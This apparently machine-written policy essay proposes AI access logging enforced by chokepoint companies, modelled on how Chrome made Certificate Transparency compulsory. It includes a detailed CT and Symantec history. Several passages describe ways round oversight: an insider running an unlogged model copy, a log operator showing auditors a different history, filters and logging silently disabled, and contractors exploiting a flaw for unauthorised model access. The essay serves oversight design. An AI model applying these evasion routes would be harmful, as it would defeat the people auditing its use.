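# Chokepoint companies as enforcers of AI access logging

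## What is an AI access log, and why must someone refuse unlogged use?

An AI access log is a record of who used a frontier model, when, with what privileges and for what purpose. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a handful of companies build them. Those companies already keep records of their ordinary customers, at least for billing. Access logging as a check on power would also cover the company's own staff and leadership, and would let outsiders verify that nobody had altered the log.

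The precedent is Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public logs for the certificates websites use to prove their identity. CT became near-universal largely because Google's Chrome browser began rejecting unlogged certificates, and AI does not yet have an equivalent to that refusal.

### Privileged access

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company uses an unreleased model. His copy has no safeguards, so it answers requests that the public version would refuse. He asks it how to break into a rival's network, or which officials a pressure campaign should target. This is an example of privileged access, in which insiders or favoured customers can use unreleased models, versions without safeguards, or a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can copy and run).

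The request is invented, but developers commonly have the means to carry it out. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that developers run their best models internally for weeks or months before any release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before releasing it. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it told the public. Developers also make "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual safety filters, to test what a model can do. Some models are never meant for release. According to the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and that the company intends for internal use only.

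Executives are difficult insiders to oversee because they can influence the internal reviews that should catch them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make this point in *AI Integrity*, citing Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents for concentrated power without accountability. They also worry about junior engineers, who handle training pipelines and weights directly and attract less attention than executives. Their concern is mostly tampering with models, but the same problem arises when the wrong person uses a model that hasn't been tampered with. At the extreme, a small group with exclusive use of a very capable AI might seize power with its help.

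Suppose the company does log the executive's session, but on its own servers, run by staff who report to him. The log restrains him only if he expects someone who can act on it to read it. Nobody outside the company knows the log exists. The people inside who could read it depend on him for their jobs, and he can order them to delete it or to keep logs for only a week. A secret log might still help an investigator years later, if it survives, but it gives the executive little reason to hesitate at the time.

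### What a tamper-evident log can show

Part of the remedy is a tamper-evident log, which lets outsiders detect whether anyone has deleted or changed an entry. It uses hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

The log's operator hashes every entry, then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint remains. The whole structure is a Merkle tree and the last fingerprint is its root. The operator signs the root and publishes it. Two kinds of proof then become possible:

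- **Inclusion.** To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator hands over the neighbouring fingerprints on the path from that entry up to the root. The verifier recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. For a million entries the path has about twenty steps, since each level halves the number of fingerprints and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.
- **Consistency.** To prove that today's log merely extends last month's, the operator hands over fingerprints from which a verifier can rebuild both the old root and the new one. This works only if every old entry still stands, unchanged, where it stood before.

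An operator who has removed an entry cannot produce the consistency proof. The operator could still show one history to the auditor and another to everyone else, so the people who check the log have to compare the roots they receive.

An operator can publish a log's root while keeping the entries private. This matters for AI because a log of prompts would be full of trade secrets and sometimes dangerous material. The operator can mix a random value into each entry before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents from the fingerprint, and later reveal particular entries to an authorised reader. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) propose something similar for training data. A developer commits to its dataset and can later prove that a given item is or is not in it. They also released software that signs openly shared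 models and records the signatures in a public log, which helps users check that a downloaded model is the one its publisher signed. These tools do not cover who used a model or why, but the cryptography would be fairly easy to adapt for that purpose.

### What it cannot show

A tamper-evident log reveals changes to recorded entries, but not uses that nobody recorded. If the executive has someone run a copy of the model on a machine with logging turned off, the log stays consistent, and every proof an auditor requests will check out.

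Something close to this has already happened by accident. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August risk report, says the filters did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

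Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it had a model read every human message from the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so there was probably no harm. But if Anthropic had kept its log of flagged traffic in a Merkle tree with a published root, the tree would still have passed every check for eleven months, because the missing entries never reached it. Someone could have kept entries out of the log deliberately with that setting alone.

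The same report describes a few contractors who exploited a flaw to obtain an API key (a credential for sending requests to a model) and used models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, but it found out from an outside tip.

### What frontier developers log now

No frontier developer appears to publish a log of insider access that outsiders can verify. Outsiders have only prose descriptions of developers' internal monitoring.

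Anthropic has published the most. Its February 2026 risk report has sections on automatic monitoring of staff use of Claude Code (its coding agent), checks of proposed code changes and the security of model weights. Anthropic later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage" and was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Some forms therefore remain outside that monitoring, and stopping an employee who deliberately weakens protections is a different problem from preventing accidents. thezvi notes that the August risk report also lists an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

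Anthropic recommends stronger protection against insiders than it has in place itself. Its safety policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders, including the chief executive, as thezvi reports with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Delaney and colleagues quote a passage from the company's February risk report that excludes "sophisticated insiders" from what its current security standard covers. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a section on external review of risk reports. The trust that helps govern the company can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so as of August, according to The Next Web.

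The public record is thinner for other developers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, which teams handle incidents and how employees can raise concerns. It also reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. This is real outside scrutiny, but an occasional inspection does not provide a continuous record of who used what. The Next Web observes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures, so the lack of known logging gaps elsewhere is weak evidence that there are none.

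Existing rules do not close this gap. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address risk from internal use in some way. But Charnock and colleagues point out that SB 53 and the EU code do not specify what a developer must disclose about its internal deployments. Their own list of disclosures includes roughly how many employees can access internal models and under what restrictions, partly because this would help outsiders judge how concentrated control over these systems is. However, employee access is not among the four disclosures they select as having the best ratio of benefit to burden.

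Delaney and colleagues go further, asking developers to report the number of people at each tier of access, the number who can use variants with reduced safety filters, and "whether all interactions are logged". They want most of this to go to regulators in a confidential annex, reasonably arguing that a detailed account of the defences would help a malicious insider. Even so, the regulator would receive a statement that logging takes place, but not the log or a root against which to check one.

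It seems auditors will not soon be able to close the gap by certifying that a developer's log is complete. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to cover internal deployment, and they define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best of current practice. The two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and only the highest lets an auditor rule out material deception by the company. Certifying that a log is complete seems to require that level of assurance, because the auditor would have to rule out an unlogged copy of the model running somewhere. A narrower check on logging alone might be easier than a full audit at that level, but nobody has demonstrated one at a frontier developer.

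### The empty place

CT faced the same problem with unsubmitted entries and worked around it without requiring auditors to search every certificate authority's premises. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. In 2011 an attacker broke into one, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and obtained false certificates, which let their holder impersonate other people's websites. CT was the response, and it divides the work among four parties.

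A CA submits each certificate to a log. The log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise that it has recorded the certificate or soon will, and the CA attaches the SCT to the certificate. Monitors read the logs and alert a site's owner to certificates that the owner never requested. When a browser connects to a site, it refuses a certificate that lacks SCTs. Logging lets the site's owner find a bad certificate and hold the CA to account, but, as Meiklejohn and colleagues stress, it does not show that a certificate is good.

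| Role in CT | What it does | Counterpart for AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Issues certificates and submits them to a log | The developer or host that grants access and submits a record of it |
| Log | Records entries, returns timestamps, publishes a root | An operator independent of the developer |
| Monitor | Reads the log and raises the alarm | An auditor, regulator or board member with the right to read entries |
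| Browser | Refuses a certificate without timestamps | Empty |

Institutions and software that already exist in some form could fill the middle two rows. Monitoring would be harder than on the web, because a site's owner knows which certificates they ordered, while an auditor reading an access log has to judge whether a stated purpose is honest.

The last row poses a different problem. In CT, the browser is the relying party, the one that must decide whether to accept something and can refuse it if it isn't logged. A certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so a CA that skips the log has a certificate it cannot use. But the executive in his own company's data centre doesn't have to present anything to anyone, and the model responds to him whether or not the session is logged.

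Voluntary participation has a poor record even where people have little to hide. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lets publishers sign their uploads, but fewer than 2% of its models are signed, Meiklejohn and colleagues report. The main repository for Python software also made signatures optional, had similarly low uptake, and dropped them. Maven Central, a repository for Java software, requires a signature before publishing a package. Clumsy key management explains some of the low uptake elsewhere, so Maven Central's refusal of unsigned packages is not the only difference between these cases. But the incentives are worse for privileged AI use, because the people whose sessions most need to be logged have the most reason not to log them.

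Somebody would therefore have to create a check that blocks unlogged use and that insiders cannot bypass. The natural candidates are chokepoints, which are suppliers or gateways that many others depend on and cannot easily replace. Chipmakers, cloud hosts and the few leading AI developers might each qualify. A chokepoint is an enforcer if it refuses service or acceptance when somebody breaks the logging rule. Its veto is its power to stop a use by refusing it.

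Could any of these companies enforce AI access logging the way browsers enforce certificate logging, so that a frontier model would not run, or would be useless to the person running it, unless its use was logged? What would the company gain by doing this? A company that can stop unlogged use may also be able to stop other uses, which matters because the case for access logs began with the worry that too few people control these systems.

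## How did Certificate Transparency become compulsory?

In the summer of 2018, seven years after the break-in at DigiNotar, Chrome began blocking new unlogged certificates from every publicly trusted CA. Google had started with a mild penalty on one small class of certificates and widened the rule as CAs learned to comply.

### From a break-in to a voluntary standard

An attacker obtained more than 500 false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, in July 2011, and somebody used them to intercept web traffic from Iran, according to Certificate Transparency's own history, *Our Story*. Any publicly trusted CA could issue a certificate for any website, so DigiNotar's weak security exposed Google's users in Iran. The major browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days of each other, according to Grindal, Mueller and Srivastava's *Non-governmental Governance of Trust on the Internet* (2024). This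 did not prevent other CAs from issuing false certificates.

Google engineers designed CT. Google opened the first log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates its web crawler had already found. In June the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the CT specification. DigiCert, a large CA, opened the first log outside Google that September.

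The specification did not oblige anyone to use Certificate Transparency, so any compulsion would have to come from browser makers' own policies. Laurie (2014), in *Certificate Transparency*, a draft of the successor specification, wrote that browsers can require every certificate they accept to be logged. Anyone who finds a bad certificate can ask the CA to revoke it, or ask browser makers to drop the CA.

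### Extended-validation certificates, 2015

In September 2013, Sleevi, Palmer and colleagues (2013) told CAs about the Chrome team's plans in *Upcoming changes to Google Chrome's certificate handling*. They posted it to the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body in which CAs and browser makers agree on rules for issuing certificates. The first target was extended-validation (EV) certificates, for which a CA checks a business's legal identity as well as its control of a web address. When a site had an EV certificate, Chrome displayed the company's legal name next to the address. From January 1, 2015, it would do so only if the certificate met Chrome's logging policy. Otherwise, the site would still load without a warning but would look like a site with an ordinary certificate.

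CAs disagreed about the plan. Rowley (2013), replying in the same thread for DigiCert, strongly supported CT and reported that one developer had set it up in about a week. DigiCert wanted Google to require logging for all certificates. Stradling (2013), of the CA Comodo, answered that Google wanted this too, once it had some experience with EV. He also asked how DigiCert could already be offering CT to customers "in any meaningful way" when no browser yet trusted any log. Hall (2013), of the CA Trend Micro, preferred to introduce CT in stages, with testing along the way.

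But many CAs regarded CT as overhead that would slow their sales, according to Grindal and colleagues. Ryan Sleevi, the Google engineer who usually spoke for Chrome in these discussions, complained in February 2014 that CAs had made their unease clear but had been vague about what would reduce it. He asked them to name specific technical and timing problems (Sleevi (2014), *CT discussion at CABF*).

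To soften the start of the EV rule, Google listed some existing certificates that were already in a log but had no SCTs attached, and Chrome treated these as compliant until June 2017. At first the list preserved the company name on more than 70% of EV connections.

### One misbehaving CA, 2016

The next rule applied only to Symantec, then a very large CA, which had issued test certificates for domains without their owners' knowledge. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) announced that Symantec would have to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016. Chrome would reject any of these that were not logged, a much harsher penalty than hiding a company name.

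This broke some websites. Symantec gave customers an option, intended for private internal sites, to strip full domain names from the logged entries. Several large public websites selected it by accident, and Chrome rejected the resulting SCTs. CT problems briefly made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in September 2016, and 0.3% five weeks later. If Google had started with every CA, many more sites might have broken in the same week.

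### All new certificates, 2016 to 2018

In *Announcement*, Sleevi (2016) extended the plan to everyone. Chrome would stop trusting unlogged certificates issued in October 2017 or later. He invited anyone whose use case CT served badly to bring it to the IETF, preferably within three months.

The CAs' replies were mostly about consequences. Doug Beattie of GlobalSign wanted the written policy to spell out the penalty. He pointed out that losing the EV display mattered little to some customers, while losing Chrome's trust altogether was "much more severe". Bruce Morton of Entrust asked whether a CA could still issue a certificate without logging it. Sleevi said it could, but that Chrome would not trust that certificate by default. Within weeks, the CAs' trade group applauded the decision in PKI Consortium's *Google Certificate Transparency (CT) to Expand to All Certificates Types* (2016), saying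 its members had been preparing for this since the EV rule.

Google then made two concessions. The first was a later deadline. In February 2017 it hosted a two-day conference for 55 people, including log operators, CAs, rival browser makers, academics and staff who worked on the US government's certificates. In April, Sleevi (2017) announced in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* that the deadline would move to April 2018. His main stated reason was to support other browsers, whose makers were now working out what they wanted from CT. He also wanted to address log operators' concerns and give companies time to manage their own certificates.

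The second concession was an exemption for companies' internal systems. In *CT Enforcement logic on Chrome*, Bowen (March 2017) asked for a setting that would let administrators exempt a particular CA on the machines they managed. Sleevi replied that leaving this out had been "an intentional decision". By 2018 Chrome had such a setting, but it covered only some older CAs, many run by governments, and CAs that issue certificates to one named organisation.

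Some companies wanted to log certificates without the full domain name, since the names of internal systems can reveal what a company is working on. Google rejects every such proposal in *Certificate Transparency*, its documentation for Chrome's developers, because a dishonest CA could hide a false certificate in the same way. A company that wants privacy can instead get one certificate covering all the subdomains of an address, or run a private CA that only its own machines trust.

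Google's *CT Policy Days Breakout Session Notes* (2017) record that in November 2017 some subordinate CAs, which operate under a larger CA's root certificate, still considered the April 2018 deadline "unreasonable". The Chrome team was worried about any public CA that couldn't comply with more than a year's notice, and it kept the deadline.

The final rule covered certificates issued after April 30, 2018. Let's Encrypt, a free CA that has since become the largest by number of certificates, began embedding SCTs in all its new certificates around this time, as Feisty Duck's *Certificate Transparency Logging Is Now Mandatory* noted. Chrome started blocking noncompliant certificates on July 24, with version 68. A US government notice, *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, warned that staff would see errors on some federal intranet sites and advised agencies to turn off the check for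 those sites on government machines.

Because the cut-off was based on the date of issue, Chrome would still accept an unlogged certificate with an earlier date, and a dishonest CA could backdate one. Logs had already helped expose the Chinese CA WoSign for backdating certificates. The loophole closed as the older certificates expired. Blocking every unlogged certificate immediately would have broken a large part of the web.

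### Apple and Firefox

Apple followed within months. Spann and Basile (2018), in *Apple Program Updates*, told the CA/Browser Forum in June that Apple would require SCTs for certificates issued after October 15, 2018. The rule covers apps as well as Safari, and an app can lose its connection to its own servers if their certificate doesn't comply.

Mozilla didn't enforce CT in Firefox until 2025. It had an experimental version years earlier but left it turned off, partly because the check slowed down connections and nobody had found out why. Some of its developers also doubted that CT gave enough security to justify the work. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced the change that February, and Firefox for Android got it later in the year, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4*. When asked how Mozilla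 had overcome its old objections, Keeler agreed that the design was complicated for the fairly weak security it delivered in practice, but she thought it was useful anyway.

By then, Mozilla risked little by requiring Certificate Transparency. Keeler told site owners that a site that worked in Chrome and Safari should work in Firefox too. Firefox even derives its list of trusted logs from Google's.

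### What Chrome checks when a page loads

The details have changed over the years. This is roughly the current procedure, from Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* and the account Sleevi gave Bowen of the order of the steps:

1. The website sends its certificate, along with others that link it to a root certificate belonging to a CA. Chrome checks the signatures, the dates and the site's name. If something is wrong here, the user gets an ordinary certificate error.
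2. Chrome works out whether the root is publicly trusted, meaning that it came with the browser or operating system. If an employer installed it on the machine, Chrome does not require logging.
3. Chrome collects the SCTs. Usually the CA has embedded them in the certificate, but the site's server can also send them while the connection is being set up.
4. Chrome verifies the signature on each SCT, using the public key of the log that issued it. Only logs on Chrome's list count, and Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* sets out how an operator applies to join that list.
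5. Chrome counts the valid SCTs. A certificate with embedded SCTs needs two if it lasts up to 180 days and three if it lasts longer, and they must come from at least two log operators.
6. If there are too few, Chrome looks for an exemption set by whoever manages the device. If it finds none, it refuses the connection.

Chrome relies on the log operator's signed promise to include the certificate, without checking that the certificate is in the log. This is quick (a median of about a millisecond in 2018), and the browser never has to process a Merkle tree. Someone else has to confirm that the logs contain the promised certificates.

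Chrome was already running the check on every certificate in March 2017, more than a year before the general rule took effect. Sleevi told Bowen that the main change would be to the default, with Chrome rejecting rather than accepting a certificate that failed the check and matched no special rule. The long preparation was mostly meant to help parties other than Chrome.

When the main page fails the Certificate Transparency check, the user sees a full-page warning with the error code `NET::ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED`. Users can usually click past this warning, unless the site uses a security setting that forbids it. When only part of the page fails, such as a script or an image from another server, that part doesn't load and the page may look broken for no obvious reason.

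A CA that issues an unlogged certificate does not break Chrome's CT policy, under which the certificate is not misissued but will "simply fail to validate". Participants at the November 2017 meeting discussed making logging a condition of being in the root store instead. That would have made every unlogged certificate a violation by the CA, even one that a customer had asked it to keep private. By enforcing the rule in the browser, Google could reject unlogged certificates without punishing the CAs that issued them.

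### How well it worked

The best measurements are in a 2019 paper by Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*. They combined several kinds of data:

- usage statistics from Chrome, which then had more than two billion installations
- error reports from users who had agreed to send them
- records from Google's web crawler for three lists of websites, the longest with about 1.9 million
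- the contents of 36 CT logs
- 75 threads about CT errors on Chrome's help forum

Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other people's websites. The paper credits these two companies with much of CT's success, so the authors were partly evaluating their own work. But nobody outside Google had comparable data on what Chrome's users experienced.

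In the week ending February 1, 2018, three months before the general deadline, 63.2% of HTTPS connections (encrypted connections that rely on certificates) complied with Chrome's policy. Chrome's existing rules covered only about 15% of connections then, so Chrome would not have penalized most of the compliant connections if they had failed to comply. Some CAs, however, had started early because they knew the general rule was coming.

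By the week ending September 2, Chrome required logging on 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. That is very high compliance for a rule that had been in force for about six weeks, but the figure is a share of connections, so it mostly reflects popular sites. The number of websites in the error reports rose from 119 in early July to 9,649 in early September. Of the ten sites that caused the most errors, eight were government sites, and all ten lacked SCTs.

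The EV rule shows most clearly how CAs responded to a deadline. Google announced the rule in September 2013, but most CAs only began embedding SCTs in EV certificates the month before it took effect in January 2015. Waiting was partly sensible, because an SCT had no use until Chrome recognised the log that issued it. Still, the other CAs had over a year to do work that DigiCert had shown could take as little as a week.

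A few CAs rarely included SCTs in their EV certificates. Between January 2015 and July 2018, SwissSign left SCTs out of 90% of the roughly 1,900 EV certificates it issued, and Verizon's CA left them out of all but six of more than 8,500. Losing the company name display was probably too small a penalty to matter to these companies, since earlier research had suggested that users may not notice when the name is missing.

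Users often ignored the harsher penalty as well. They clicked through 47.8% of CT warnings in the July week and 49.0% in the September week, compared with about 28% of all certificate warnings that Chrome let them bypass. The rate for phishing and malware warnings was 4.9%. Stark and colleagues don't know why users bypassed CT warnings more often than other certificate warnings, which look almost the same. Users may have done so because the CT warnings appeared on sites they already trusted and needed, such as government portals and banks.

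A browser's refusal of a certificate can be effective even if half of users ignore the warning. If 60% of a site's visitors use Chrome and half of them turn back, the site loses about 30% of its visits until it gets a new certificate. Few customers would buy from a CA whose certificates caused such a loss. But users who click through the warning are still exposed if the certificate really is false.

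### Did Google do this alone?

There is a good case that Chrome's market share made Certificate Transparency (CT) compulsory. Computer Weekly's *Google Chrome helps clean up certificate authority industry* reported in 2018 that Chrome had about 60% of the market and was using "its market dominance" to improve the behaviour of certificate authorities (CAs). A CA could hardly sell certificates that failed for most of the public. Stark and colleagues' graph of logging over time also matches the dates of Google's rules. Adoption rose slowly after the EV rule, jumped in mid-2016 with the Symantec rule, stayed flat through most of 2017 and rose again as April 2018 approached. GlobalSign began embedding signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) in all its certificates in autumn 2017 because of the coming rule. No other major browser enforced CT during this period.

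Google also made clear that it would set the terms. When CAs tried to develop a common CT policy in January 2014, Sleevi (2014) called this "quite premature" in *Time in Mountain View to discuss business rules around CT* and said that Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, would develop its requirements as it thought best for its users.

Cloudflare is the main complication because it logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of its sites. Stark and colleagues counted how many of the websites that complied in January 2018 had one of four likely reasons for doing so. The first three reasons in the table come from Chrome's rules, including the one GlobalSign was anticipating.

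| Websites examined | EV certificate | Symantec certificate | GlobalSign certificate | Cloudflare certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 most popular | 13.4% | 26.8% | 10.3% | 42.4% |
| 1.9 million visited by Chrome users | 15.8% | 37.7% | 12.3% | 26.6% |
| 459,000 from a web archive's list | 15.9% | 30.8% | 9.4% | 42.5% |

The categories overlap, since a site can have an EV certificate from Symantec. So Chrome's rules explain at most about half of the compliant sites in the top 10,000, and at most about two-thirds in the largest sample. Cloudflare's real share is probably a little higher than the table shows, because the count leaves out certificates that customers supplied themselves, which Cloudflare also logged.

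This is strong evidence that Google didn't do everything, but much weaker evidence that CT would have spread by goodwill, because Cloudflare made one decision for a very large number of websites, whose owners mostly didn't have to do anything. Stark and colleagues doubt that CT would have caught on without large companies like Google and Cloudflare behind it. They contrast it with key pinning, an earlier defence against false certificates that each site owner had to configure. Site owners found it hard to get right, few adopted it, and Google eventually decided to remove it from Chrome.

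Google also risked losing users by enforcing CT before other browsers did. When a site fails in one browser but works in others, users are likely to blame the browser. Chrome's users did this in late 2016, when a bug made out-of-date copies of the browser show CT errors on sites that weren't at fault. In 14 of the 75 help-forum threads, people mentioned that other browsers worked or that they would switch. One had downloaded another browser and was starting to like it. Forum users are a small and unusually annoyed sample, so the threads don't show how many people left. The risk of losing users helps explain why Google exempted old certificates, started with small groups and wanted other browsers to join.

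Grindal and colleagues studied the CA/Browser Forum using nearly ten years of minutes, its ballots, and interviews with ten of its participants. They argue that the conflict over CT ended because browsers acted unilaterally and CAs gradually accepted CT and cooperated. Browser makers are powerful because they control the root stores, but they can't dictate everything, because users who see too many warnings may switch to a less secure browser.

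That seems right, although I would put more weight on the unilateral part than the word "combined" suggests. The CAs and their customers obtained a later date and some exemptions, but they never got to vote on whether logging would become compulsory, because browser makers enforce CT through their own policies rather than the rules Forum members vote on. The interviewees were also among the Forum's most active members, who might be inclined to see its history as cooperative.

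The 2018 rule did not burden the CAs much, which probably mattered as much as the negotiations. The technical work was modest, the rule applied equally to their competitors, and each CA could do the work once for all its customers.

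## What power did browser makers gain over certificate authorities?

Before Certificate Transparency existed, browser makers could already ruin a certificate authority (CA). A public CA depends on having its root certificate in the root stores of the major browsers and operating systems, and the companies that run those stores can remove it. They did this to DigiNotar in 2011, before the first log opened. Logging made this power easier to use by giving browser makers evidence of CAs' mistakes and, later, a way to cut off a CA's new certificates while its old ones kept working.

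### Power from the root store

*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, describes the terms on which the main root stores accepted CAs around the start of 2019. Under Microsoft's contract, Microsoft alone decided whether to include a CA and could end the arrangement at its discretion. It could also demand an outside audit of a CA's operations, going back to any date it chose. Apple could likewise remove a root at its discretion.

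Google did not yet have a full root store. Chrome generally used the operating system's list, but Google reserved the right to distrust any CA on it. In its policy, Google compared a CA that betrayed its users to a police officer covering up a crime, and promised "no consideration as to the collateral damage" of removing one. Chrome had about 68% of desktop browsing at the time, so a CA that lost its trust could sell few certificates, even if Microsoft and Apple still trusted it. Google launched its own root programme in 2022.

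### Symantec, 2015 to 2018

On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued an EV precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. A precertificate is a signed draft that a CA sends to a log to get SCTs before it issues the real certificate. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) explained in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google found the precertificate through the logs. Chrome had required EV certificates to be logged since that January. The precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think that users had been at risk. One of the logs containing it belonged to DigiCert, so others could confirm that it existed without relying on Google.

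Symantec investigated its testing and disclosed 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. Google then found several more using only the logs and, in Sleevi's words, "a few minutes of work". After another audit, Symantec reported a further 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had ever registered. Google's order that Symantec log everything from June 2016 followed these disclosures. Google also demanded an explanation of each failure and an outside audit, which had to check whether Symantec protected its internal logs from tampering. Symantec fired three employees, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*.

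The second round began outside Google in January 2017, when Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, searched the public logs and posted roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs. The certificates contained words like "test" or "example". Symantec determined that 127 had come from its own CAs. Mozilla traced the problem to CrossCert, a Korean company that could issue certificates under Symantec's authority. CrossCert's staff had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no process for reviewing the overrides. CrossCert had also narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec failed to notice for some time. Three other partners could also issue certificates under Symantec's authority, and one had untrained staff doing it.

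#### 127 or 30,000?

On March 23, 2017, Google announced that the number of certificates in question had grown from an initial 127 to "at least 30,000", issued over several years. In a reply reproduced in Bernoff's *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, put the number of faulty certificates at 127, and denied any harm to consumers. It also complained that Google had singled it out even though the incident involved several CAs.

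Symantec's figure of 127 covered only certificates that had been shown to be faulty. Google's figure of roughly 30,000 probably covered every active certificate issued by four partners whose checks nobody could rely on. According to a list Symantec gave Mozilla, CrossCert had issued 10,603 of these, Certisign 13,521, Certsuperior 4,430 and Certisur 2,935, for a total of 31,489.

Google's wording blurred this difference by describing all 30,000 certificates as part of the "scope of misissuance". But Symantec's number was not a good measure of the problem either. Symantec had promised to recheck all of CrossCert's certificates, and to redo any from the other partners whose original checks looked deficient. Mozilla pointed out that Symantec was judging those checks by the partners' own records, which their poor audits gave reason to doubt. A CA that can't show it checked who was asking for a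 certificate has failed seriously, even if most of the customers were honest.

#### Distrust in stages

Symantec was too big to cut off overnight, so Google proposed to distrust its certificates gradually, and revised the plan twice in four months. Symantec's certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in January 2015, and 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox performed, although Google thought the 42% overstated the impact because it was weighted towards busy sites.

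| Google's plan | Certificates from before June 2016 | Certificates from June 2016 on | New certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Chrome's longest accepted lifetime falls in steps from 33 months to 9 | The same | Symantec may issue them for up to 9 months |
| May 2017 | Chrome rejects them in two steps, in August 2017 and January 2018 | Chrome accepts them if they meet its logging policy | An independent CA issues them from August 2017 |
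| July 2017 | Chrome rejects them from April 2018 | Chrome rejects them from October 2018 | An independent CA issues them from December 2017 |

The March plan would also have stopped Chrome, for at least a year, from displaying the company name on sites with Symantec's EV certificates. Website owners objected that they would suffer for Symantec's mistakes. One owner, who had already lost sites when browsers dropped StartCom, a cheaper CA, complained that Google was again punishing bystanders. Others answered that a browser can't keep trusting a CA's certificates once the CA's checks have proved unreliable.

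The revisions gave website owners more time but were harsher on Symantec. The March plan would have let Symantec keep issuing certificates itself. The May plan, which Gervase Markham (2017) of Mozilla forwarded to Mozilla's security list for comment, required another CA to run the infrastructure and check every applicant. Symantec could issue certificates itself again only after it had built a new system and the major root stores had accepted it.

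Mozilla had wanted to reject the oldest certificates in December 2017. Markham, in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (2017), told Mozilla's community that keeping this date would mean "leading on compatibility risk", with sites breaking in Firefox while still working in Chrome. Mozilla would accept Google's date unless someone decided otherwise within a few days. Mozilla later scheduled Firefox to reject the oldest certificates in May 2018, a month after Chrome. Google had opened the discussion through a public process meant for changes to web features, but it skipped that process's approval step and treated the matter as a "product-level decision".

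On August 2, less than a week after the final plan, Symantec agreed to sell the business to DigiCert for about $950 million in cash and roughly 30% of DigiCert's shares (Symantec, 2017). Symantec had bought it from VeriSign for $1.28 billion in 2010, according to eWeek's *Symantec Selling SSL Certificate Business to DigiCert for $950M*. With the shares included, Symantec may not have lost much, so Google did not destroy the value of the business. But Fortune's *Symantec Plans to Sell This Business for Nearly $1 Billion* (2017) described the sale as extricating Symantec from its feud with Google, and Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) noted that Symantec was selling instead of building the new infrastructure. The sale closed on October 31, according to Channel Futures' *DigiCert Wraps Symantec Website Security, PKI Acquisition* (2017), so one of the largest CAs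 in the world had left the business within eight months of Google's first proposal.

Google had good grounds for what it did. Mozilla's own list of Symantec's problems had 17 entries, and Symantec confirmed that the information was accurate. Mozilla struck out two entries after hearing Symantec's side and judged some of the others minor, but several were serious, including partners issuing EV certificates without the required audits. Mozilla admitted, though, that it had not objected when it first received some of Symantec's bad audit reports. CAs could break the rules for years without consequence until a browser maker decided to add up the violations.

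### What the logs added

The logs changed who could find a bad certificate. Before CT, a false certificate was usually discovered only if someone encountered it in use or the CA admitted to it. Symantec's own investigation in 2015 missed certificates that Google found in minutes. The person who found the bad certificates in 2017 didn't work for a browser maker. The logs give browser makers more power because they can act on evidence that a CA can't easily deny. They also restrain browser makers somewhat, since outsiders can examine the same evidence and judge whether a punishment is proportionate.

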